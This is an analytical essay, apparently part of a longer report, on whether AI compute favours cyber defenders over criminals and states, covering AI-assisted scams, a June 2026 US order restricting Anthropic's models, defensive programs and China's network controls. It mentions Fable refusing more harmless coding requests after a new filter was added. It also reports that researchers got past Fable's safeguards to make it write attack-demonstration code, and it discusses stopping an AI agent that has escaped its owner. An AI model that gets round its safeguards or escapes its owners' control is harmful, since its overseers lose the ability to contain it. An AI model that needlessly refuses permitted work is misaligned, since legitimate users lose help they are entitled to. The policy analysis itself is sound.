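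Chainalysis found that scam operations that had paid AI vendors from their wallets took in $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. AI may not explain this 4.5-fold difference, because the AI-linked operations were also nine times as active and may have been larger to begin with. Larger operations are more likely to buy tools of every kind.

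The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that a deepfake meant to fool an identity check costs about $20 and takes about 30 minutes to make. These deepfakes pass the standard test for a live face 58% of the time, so each success costs about $34 on average.

A scam compound could give every worker a model for very little money. If each of the industry's 300,000 workers used a million tokens a day, the whole industry would pay about $1.3 million a year at the UK institute's price for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If chatting costs 100 times as much per token as the institute's test did, the bill is $130 million, or 0.3% of the industry's estimated profit.

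### Do criminals need AI at all?

MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026) that criminals use whatever is cheap and good enough, which usually means buying it from other criminals. They can already buy malware, phishing campaigns, stolen logins and access to company networks as services. In his view, nearly all of these cost less than building the same thing with AI, and work much better.

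He also points out that attacks were automated long before chatbots. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

The step that ransomware gangs still do by hand is moving from one infected computer to an administrator's account after the break-in. One view is that an ordinary script could do this on most networks, and that gangs haven't written one because they already win often enough. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine. That time had been falling since before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain the whole trend.

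His argument about price is already out of date. He calculates that Claude Mythos Preview cost $8,000 to $42,000 per successful attack on the UK institute's small test network, and says a criminal could hire several people for that. Three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on a much harder network cost about 50 to 250 times less, so hired hackers would now have to charge very little to compete.

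His claim that few criminals have adopted AI is harder to settle. He has spent more than a decade studying criminals' servers and source code, which gives him a view few outsiders have. Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated uses AI agents, but that doesn't refute him, because Anthropic doesn't see the criminals who don't use AI.

The argument about services is stronger, but it doesn't show that AI will stay out of crime. A gang that rents a phishing service won't care whether a model writes the emails, and the seller will use one as soon as it is cheaper than a person. UNICRI finds that scam syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to others, and UNODC's regional representative compared the syndicates to corporate franchises. Most criminals may therefore come to use AI through their suppliers without deciding to adopt it.

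### What limits them more than compute

Getting victims to pay seems to be a bigger problem for ransomware gangs than finding more of them. The gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but their income hardly changed, so they earned about a third less per claimed attack. They may have exaggerated their claims or moved to smaller victims, but the falling share of victims who pay must explain much of the drop. A victim who has good backups, or who doubts that the gang will keep its word, has little reason to pay, however many chips the gang rents. Trust is a problem among criminals too, since someone who buys stolen access can't sue if it doesn't work.

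Access to a network can be a bottleneck for a gang that wants a particular victim. Most gangs are less selective and either buy access from specialists or use what automated scanning finds. More compute would help them gain access only if the model could get into networks that those methods can't.

Launderers take a share of what criminals earn. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). An AI budget of $400 million would be about 0.5% of the total, so laundering wouldn't stop a scam syndicate from renting chips. Laundering matters more because it gives the authorities a place to intervene. The Treasury cut off Huione, a Cambodian group that moved money for the Prince Group, from the American financial system,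 then had to propose extending the ban to a related payment company because Huione was trying to evade it.

Staffing is the limit that AI is most likely to remove. Scam compounds hold people from at least 80 countries, partly because they need workers who can write to victims in the victims' own languages. Recruiters advertise for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and Swedish, among others, and a model writes all of these well. Models are attractive even to bosses who pay their workers nothing, because workers can escape or talk to the police. It is hard to predict whether this would lead compounds to free their captives or just to use models alongside them.

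### A hospital and a pensioner

For a hospital, the gang's ability to pay for the attack matters much more than its 0.01% share of the world's compute. Defenders hold most of that compute, and it can still help the hospital when a software company uses it to fix a flaw before the gang finds it. Once the gang is inside the network, the response is often too slow for reasons that compute can't fix. MalwareTech describes companies where an alert passes through several departments before anyone acts, which can take days. If the last step alone takes 30 minutes, an intruder who needs 29 minutes will succeed even if an AI reads the alert instantly.

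He adds that defense is harder for an AI than attack, because the attacker's model gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked, while the defender's has to sort real alarms from false ones and keep the business running. This makes r large in the inequality, at least for defense that starts only once an attack is under way. He prefers measures that need no AI, such as giving every computer a different administrator password and automatically disconnecting a machine when someone tries to steal logins from it. These are cheap, but disconnecting the wrong machine is a greater risk for a hospital than for most organizations.

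The gap between earnings and compute costs is wider when the target is a pensioner. Americans over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, 59% more than the year before, and an average of $38,500 per complaint. Suppose a scammer's model uses 10 million tokens exchanging friendly messages with one person over several months. At the UK institute's price for GLM-5.2, that costs $4.60, so the average loss from one victim would cover conversations with more than 8,000 people.

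But protection would be just as cheap. Giving each of the roughly 80 million Americans over 60 the same 10 million tokens a year, for a model that checks their messages and payments, would cost about $370 million, or 5% of what they reported losing. Defenders have many times the chips this would take, but they don't have permission to read the messages, and a victim who trusts the scammer may well ignore the warning. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which works against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented an estimated $500 million in losses since 2024, about 7% of what Americans reported losing to such scams in 2025.

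## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign users, and who belongs to the defending majority

In the majority argument, the defenders are one side that shares its compute and models. In June 2026 the US government divided the defenders by ordering Anthropic to keep its two best models from all foreigners, including allies, and Anthropic had to switch the models off for everybody. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it made people ask who belongs to the defending majority and who gets to use what it owns.

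### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

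Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a method that Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them wrote the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept almost nothing from foreign hackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and officials saw the order differently. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

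On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described those partners as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted a similar limit on its new GPT-5.6 that month. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. With the filter, Fable also refuses harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its future models and a "significant compute allocation" for testing, without giving a figure.

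The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Is using a model an export?

Earlier American export controls covered chips. A 2025 rule would have extended them to the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The Commerce Department sent the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such letters are routine, but Just Security considers the breadth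 of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks Commerce had some factual basis for worrying about those services, but the regulation doesn't obviously justify cutting off ordinary users in countries such as Canada.

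The harder question is whether a user in another country receives an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, but the same rules exclude compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can take them apart to recover something like the source code. Commerce had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such use.

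The order therefore looks vulnerable in court, but Anthropic chose to negotiate. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A weak legal basis does little to protect a foreign hospital or ministry if the provider obeys within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

### How allies reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed the world's reliance on a few American suppliers more than he blamed Washington. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said two days after the order (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source close to the talks as saying that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". AI Frontiers'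 *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for European AI from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right.

At the G7 summit in Evian on June 17, President Macron of France led talks on restoring allies' access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The European Union had less access than it seemed to. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Brussels had negotiated Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency in early June, but on July 1 a Commission spokesman was still hoping for more talks with Anthropic about joining the program. He said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

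Despite the anger, the allies kept working with the United States. In the last full week of June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

American defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. Even companies that protect American power grids could not use it for two weeks, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported a separate loss of access inside the government in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The practical damage was probably small, because older models could still do most defensive work. The order lowered the quality of the defenders' models (q_d in the inequality) but did not change their total compute.

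### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent out much of it and don't use most of it for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world total. About half of Google's share goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a good part of its share to choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook.

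Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own the other 37 percentage points or so. If they rented out all of it, and Google rented out half of its quarter of the world's compute, customers would be using about 50 of the 71 percentage points. The real figure is lower because Amazon and Microsoft also run their own AI, but customers probably still use more than half of the 71.

The companies that build the best models are among those customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, about 31% of the 20 million sold. They needed this compute for research, training and serving paying users.

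No coalition can direct how these chips are used. Amazon can't make a bank that rents its servers use them to look for flaws in a hospital's software, and Anthropic can't make Amazon do so either. The June order showed that Washington can stop a company from serving someone, which is much easier than making companies use their compute for defense.

This may change as compute concentrates. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Two companies would be easier to mobilize than thousands of cloud customers, but also easier for one government to switch off.

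### Compute that companies have promised to defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the largest defensive program with published numbers, gives selected organizations early access to the company's Mythos models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have models as good. It began in April 2026 with Anthropic and 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

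On June 2, ten days before the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. That made around 200, reportedly including Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* passes on a list of 14 countries from the Financial Times:

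- Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea
- Canada
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland

The list is incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America. It also leaves out Taiwan and Ukraine, which hackers attack constantly.

The $100 million in credits would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, which gives a rough estimate of the compute mobilized. That is 0.5% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, 0.03% of the world's, and a fifth of the 28,000 H100-equivalents China would be using if it put 1% of its compute into hacking. The true number of chips is smaller because Anthropic values the credits at its own prices, which include a margin. But members can buy more use once the credits run out, and they have their own security budgets.

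A small amount of compute can still accomplish a lot in this kind of work. Members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing them. For most of the new members, it estimates that a major attack could affect over 100 million people, so a repair at one of them protects many others. But Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals to need such tools, and 200 members is at most a thousandth of that number.

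OpenAI prefers to vet more defenders and restrict each of them less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a program in which defenders who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) adds that approved security companies can now build this access into their products. A town council that can pay for such a product could then benefit without applying to OpenAI. In Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI contrasts its approach with restricting these abilities to "a very small group of approved partners", which sounds a lot like Glasswing.

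### The case that the majority is an American bloc

A coalition with most of the world's compute would have to include the five American companies but could do without nearly everyone else. Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* quotes figures that give the United States 74.5% of the measured performance of the world's AI clusters, China 14.1% and the European Union 4.8%, so the United States would have a majority without any allies. The figures come from a personal blog and cover only measured clusters, but they fit the ownership data reasonably well.

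American law also reaches much of the technology that allies have. Three American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud services. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Washington can restrict sales of these machines because they contain American technology. Allies still have some leverage, since Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply things that the chip industry can't easily replace.

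At the G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a coalition along these lines, led by the US, with common safety rules, shared access to advanced models, and chip controls that exclude adversaries. The article published by the German Marshall Fund also calls for a coalition of like-minded countries, which would likewise leave out China, on the grounds that the existing export control groups need consensus among many members and move too slowly.

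If that is what "the defenders" means, the majority argument becomes a claim about one alliance and its leader. The claim might still be true, but most of the world's hospitals and ministries would depend on continued sharing by a government they didn't elect.

### Woodward and Rogoyski on dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else "dependent states". The two producers control about 90% of the compute used for frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from them. A dependent state can within days lose a model it uses for defense, which leaves it with worse AI than its attackers, who keep open-weight models and can still misuse closed ones through ordinary accounts.

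Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Europe despite its alliance with Washington. They think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies with duties to their shareholders.

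Most countries cannot realistically build their own frontier models. Britain's best public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A country that fills a national data center with American chips mostly replaces its dependence on American models with dependence on those chips.

They recommend a cheaper protection instead, which is for a state to keep copies of good open-weight models on its own machines, with enough chips to run them, and regularly practice switching over. They estimate that this would cost from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, plus tens of millions a year for people who can test and operate the models. That seems about right. The maker of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 chips to run it, which would cost about $1.2 million at the earlier price of about $18,000 per H100. At that price, $50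 million would buy the chips for more than 40 copies.

Governments should also negotiate for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies before a crisis starts, because Britain's reported experience in June suggests that this is difficult once one is under way. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against neglecting ordinary security in favour of AI, since patches and good passwords still give more protection per pound than training a model.

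They advise important organizations to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, which means one American and one Chinese. That advice is hard to follow. The United Arab Emirates had to limit its cooperation with China to get American chips, and few European defense ministries would send their network logs to a Chinese company. A downloaded Chinese model is much more acceptable because the logs stay in-house, but that option could also become more limited. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a statement arguing that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use.

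They concede that the June order may have been an aberration, though they expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked once. The episode is better evidence that a cutoff can happen than of how much harm one would do, because it lasted 19 days and left every older model available. A year-long cutoff of all American models would be a very different test, and it would cost the American companies a lot of foreign revenue.

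### What both blocs still share

American and Chinese networks run much of the same software. When a Glasswing member repairs a flaw in Linux, a Chinese hospital can install the repair too, and Chinese hackers can no longer use the flaw against systems that have it. Even a bloc that keeps its models to itself can't really stop others from benefiting when it fixes open-source code. It could delay that benefit by repairing its own systems first, but this would also leave some of its own members exposed.

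Open-weight models also make the blocs less distinct. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the June order made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use. The last point holds only for models people have already downloaded, and open models still trail the best closed ones on hacking.

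Crime gives the two governments more reason to work together, and one treaty is designed for that. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It commits its members to outlaw hacking and online fraud and to share electronic evidence about serious crimes. China, Russia, the EU and Britain signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The treaty does not limit what states' own hackers may do. It also lets a government refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and a government that protects a gang would give that reason.

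The Counter Ransomware Initiative has nearly the opposite membership. The White House started it in 2021, and by its 2024 meeting it had 68 members, not including China or Russia. Members share information about gangs and help each other respond to attacks, and most have pledged that their central governments won't pay ransoms. The initiative can do little about a gang in Moscow beyond making the gang's victims harder to extort.

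Direct talks about AI have been slow. The release of Mythos seems to have alarmed American officials enough to open a dialogue with China, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. In May, a participant in unofficial talks wrote in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that the two sides mean different things by "AI safety". The Chinese side is more concerned with present-day matters such as chip restrictions and content rules. In July, Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* still described the official dialogue as "upcoming". Shared software is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that there are two separate blocs than anything diplomats have agreed.

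### Counting the majority again

The table uses the cluster shares that Dubach quotes and compares several possible groups of defenders with China as the attacker.

| Defenders | Share of measured compute | Ratio to China |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except China | 85.9% | 6.1 to 1 |
| United States and EU | 79.3% | 5.6 to 1 |
| United States alone | 74.5% | 5.3 to 1 |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 11.4% | 0.8 to 1 |
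| EU alone | 4.8% | 0.3 to 1 |

Losing its allies barely changes the United States' position, but the allies go from a large majority to a minority. The EU's own position could be worse than the last row shows. If American companies owned 70% of its AI clusters, the same share as they supply of its cloud services, and Washington cut those off too, the EU would be left with about 1.4% of the total, a tenth of China's share. The June order covered only two models and no chips, but a European government that relies on the majority argument against China depends on American compute.

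Even after a cutoff, the allies would have far more compute than any criminal. By these shares, the EU has close to a million H100-equivalents, more than 3,000 times as many as the gang with 280 H100s in the earlier examples. A cutoff would hurt the allies against gangs mainly by leaving them with worse models.

Counting China among the defenders would barely change their advantage over a gang like that, which would rise from about 61,000 to 1 to about 71,000 to 1 on ChinaTalk's figures. China would contribute more through information and police work. Its companies can see who uses their models for hacking, and its police can reach the launderers who handle North Korea's stolen money. Beijing has shown it can act when it wants to, as when it took custody of Chen Zhi. But the records that would expose criminals could also expose contractors like QTFY, which sold access to victims' networks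 while working for Chinese intelligence.

China would add the most to the coalition against an AI agent that has escaped its owner. The surest way to stop such an agent is for the owner of the machines it runs on to switch them off. If China is outside the coalition, about 14% of the world's compute is in places where American requests may go unanswered. If China cooperates, the agent has far fewer places to run, though a model the size of Kimi K3 needs only a few dozen chips, so one careless or hostile provider would be enough to keep it running. Neither government would control the agent, so both would have a reason to help, unless one of them thought it was mainly the other's problem.

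## China's controlled network and the open networks of its rivals

Comparing countries by their compute leaves out how hard each one is to defend. China filters its connections to the outside world, is replacing foreign software and requires companies to report flaws they find to the government. Most American infrastructure belongs to private companies that look after their own security. If central control gives China a smaller attack surface, it needs less compute than the United States for the same protection.

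### Clarke and Knake's comparison

Richard Clarke, a former cybersecurity adviser to President George W. Bush, and Robert Knake made the best-known version of this argument in their book *Cyber War* (2010). They scored five countries on offense, defense and how little each depended on computer networks.

| Country | Offense | Low dependence | Defense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 9 | 7 | 18 |
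| Russia | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

The United States ranked last in Clarke's book despite having the best offense. *The New Vulnerability*, the New Republic's review of the book, explains why. Private companies own the networks that carry more than 90% of American military and intelligence communications, and the Department of Homeland Security had little power to protect them. The Chinese government, by contrast, controlled its own networks and could disconnect them from the global internet in a conflict. The Naval Postgraduate School reported Clarke's complaint that the American companies running pipelines and the stock market "are told, 'You're on your own'".

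The marks are subjective judgments, and adding them up assumes that a point of offense is worth as much as a point of low dependence. North Korea's total of 18 is better evidence that it would lose least in an exchange of attacks than that it would win. The New Republic's reviewer also objected that Clarke never gave China a good motive. He argued that China would hardly destroy the New York Stock Exchange unless it was already in a total war.

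China's 2010 scores are out of date. It now has more than a billion internet users, most of whom pay by phone, and over 500 million people there had used AI applications by mid-2026, according to Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. It therefore depends on its networks far more than it did in 2010. Its offense score of 5 is also too low, since *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US congressional commission USCC, called China a world leader in exploiting software flaws.

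Published rankings disagree about whether China still defends itself better than the United States, so they are weak evidence either way. The Record's *Harvard researchers say these countries have the greatest cybersecurity skills* reports that a 2020 Harvard index ranked China first for defense. Two years later, the same index had Australia, Ukraine and the United States in the top three, according to SecureWorld's *Top 30 National Cyber Power Index*. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, ranked China behind the United States because of its security weaknesses, according to OODA Loop.

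The point about private ownership has held up best. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, repeated it in a 2025 lecture. According to Stanford FSI's *Event Recap*, she argued that China's government monitors all major systems, while American law limits how far the federal government can monitor or defend infrastructure it doesn't own.

### Filters, gateways and Chinese software

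China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, inspects traffic between Chinese networks and the rest of the world. When someone in China looks up a banned site, the system can return a false address. It can also read the site's name at the start of an encrypted connection and then end the connection by sending a forged message to both computers. This works on a national scale because a few state-owned carriers run the international connections, which have traditionally passed through gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

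The Firewall's main purpose is censorship, but it has some defensive value. Pusztaszeri and Harding, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, describe it as a way to deny the United States a foothold. The government can record traffic at the gateways and block an attacker's known servers there. A careful attacker can avoid this by renting a server inside China or by hiding in encrypted traffic to a foreign site that the Firewall allows.

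Control of the gateways also helps with attacks. In 2015, a system placed alongside the Firewall altered some of the traffic from foreign visitors to Chinese websites, making the visitors' browsers flood the American site GitHub with requests. The visitors unknowingly supplied the computing power for the attack.

Beijing has also told state-owned companies to replace foreign office software and operating systems with Chinese products by 2027. This protects them against suppliers that Washington can give orders to, a risk that the June order made more credible. It also helps Chinese hackers. A government that finds a flaw in Windows has to choose between getting it fixed, which protects its own offices, and keeping it secret for use in attacks. The fewer Chinese offices use Windows, the less protection China gives up by keeping the flaw secret.

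Replacing foreign software also has a drawback for defense. China benefits when foreigners fix flaws in Windows and Linux, but far fewer people outside the country check purely Chinese programs, so China has to do more of that work with its own compute. The drawback is smaller for the leading Chinese operating systems because they are built on Linux.

### The 2021 rule on software flaws

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. In the United States, reporting is voluntary and goes to the company that can fix the flaw.

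The authorities enforced the rule early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for not reporting the flaw to the ministry.

The rule has benefits for defense. The government gets an overview of serious flaws that no American agency has, and users of its national flaw database get early warnings. Without published attack code, unskilled hackers have less to copy. But the database published fewer flaws after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery. A collection of unrepaired flaws is also a very attractive target for theft.

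China's spies could use the reports for attacks because the reports may reach them before the fix reaches users. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the industry ministry shares reports with the national computer emergency team, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the Chinese military. If a company needs 60 days to repair a flaw and an intelligence officer reads the report on day two, the officer has up to 58 days to exploit the flaw before the company repairs it. The real delay is unknown because the ministry must pass the report on but has no deadline for doing so.

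Nobody has publicly shown that Chinese hackers used a particular flaw because a company reported it under this rule. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year and thought the rule was a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. American agencies also keep flaws secret for their own use, but they have to find or buy them.

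The Ministry of State Security has a separate, older source of software flaws. It requires 151 security companies to supply flaws to its own database, and they provide at least 1,955 a year, of which at least 141 are critical. AI could far exceed that rate. Project Glasswing found 10,000 flaws in two months, which is about 30 times as fast. *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the Chinese security company 360 was already using AI to look for flaws in widely used software by April 2026. In the inequality, the reporting rule works like extra compute for the attacker, since Chinese intelligence can receive flaws that it would otherwise have to use a model to find.

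### Break-ins on controlled networks

Large leaks are strong evidence that control has not made Chinese systems secure. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell records on about a billion people, apparently from a Shanghai police database, for 10 bitcoin, then worth about $200,000. Security researchers found that a page for managing the data had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year, a mistake the Firewall could not fix. Central control made the leak worse because the police had put so many people's records in one place.

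In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of files leaked from Geedge Networks, a censorship technology company co-founded by Fang Binxing, the "father" of the Great Firewall. *Tearing Down China's "Great Firewall"* (Sobolik, 2025) discusses what the files revealed about exports of that technology. Chinese regulators evidently expect more leaks. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report a large incident within four hours. *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) gives the loss of more than a million citizens' data as an example of such an incident.

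China also says that the United States has broken into its sensitive networks. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the standard time that Chinese banks, power grids and phone networks rely on. According to the ministry, the NSA exploited the messaging service of a foreign phone brand from March 2022 to steal data from employees' phones. The ministry said the NSA then used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers, and from August 2023 used 42 hacking tools against the internal network.

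The ministry said it had stopped the attack and had solid evidence, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence, and the United States didn't confirm the account. If the account is true, a foreign agency, one of the world's best at hacking, had access to a critical Chinese institution for more than a year before Chinese investigators caught it. That would fit DeSombre's (2022) testimony to the congressional commission that China detects many American operations and has sometimes turned American tools against their makers.

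Attackers have done more visible damage in Iran and Russia, which also control their networks, than in China. In March 2025 hackers said they had stolen the records of 42 million customers of Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah. In June, during the war with Israel, the group Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, said it had destroyed the bank's data. Customers had trouble withdrawing money. Iran cut most of its connections to the global internet within days, but too late to protect the bank.

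In July 2025 the Russian airline Aeroflot canceled more than 100 flights after a cyberattack, which Russian prosecutors confirmed. Two groups that oppose the war in Ukraine claimed to have spent a year inside the airline's network and destroyed about 7,000 servers. Nobody has verified those numbers. A 2019 Russian law lets the government route and isolate the country's internet traffic, but those powers do little to stop an intruder who is already inside a company's network.

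These two cases are weaker evidence about China, which has a much larger security industry and designed its controls earlier. But they show that a country that filters traffic at its border still needs to secure each organization behind the filter. Open networks have a similar problem. In the July 2026 attack on Taiwan, a public web page led the AI agents to a guide to the government's login system.

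### When everyone runs the same software

If every ministry and state company installs the same approved products, one flaw or one bad update can affect them all. In 2017, for example, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a tax program that most Ukrainian companies used. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate.

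This risk can cancel the benefit of a small attack surface. Suppose an open country has 3,000 exposed systems and a controlled one has 1,000. Attackers have a 1% chance of breaking into each system each year, and each break-in does one unit of damage. The open country suffers an average of 30 units of damage a year, and the controlled one suffers 10. Now suppose the controlled country's systems all run the same software, and one failure could take down all 1,000, doing 1,000 units of damage. If the chance of that is more than about 2% a year, the controlled country suffers more damage on average than the open one.

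But open countries also use plenty of uniform software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights across the West. China was largely unaffected because few organizations there used CrowdStrike. Replacing foreign software therefore protects China from failures in other countries' software, but it also makes a failure in Chinese software more likely to spread.

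The gateways are another shared weakness. For 74 minutes on August 20, 2025, the Great Firewall blocked the standard channel for encrypted web traffic between China and the rest of the world. Nobody outside the government knows whether this was a test or a mistake, but an attacker who gained control of the system could do the same.

### What disconnecting would cost

Clarke thought that the ability to disconnect would give China a huge advantage in a cyberwar, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. especially vulnerable to cyberattacks*. A 2016 Deloitte study for Facebook estimated that a complete internet shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, and a moderately connected one $6.6 million. For China's 1.4 billion people, that is $0.9 billion to $3.3 billion a day, or up to about $100 billion a month.

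These figures are old, and people depend on the internet more now. They are also for a total shutdown, whereas China could cut only its foreign connections and keep domestic payments and messaging running, which should cost less. Exporters would still suffer, since China sells about $10 billion of goods abroad a day and needs foreign connections to take orders, arrange shipping and get paid.

China would also lose compute if it disconnected. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than a third of their compute abroad. Chinese hackers would also have trouble reaching foreign targets unless they worked from abroad.

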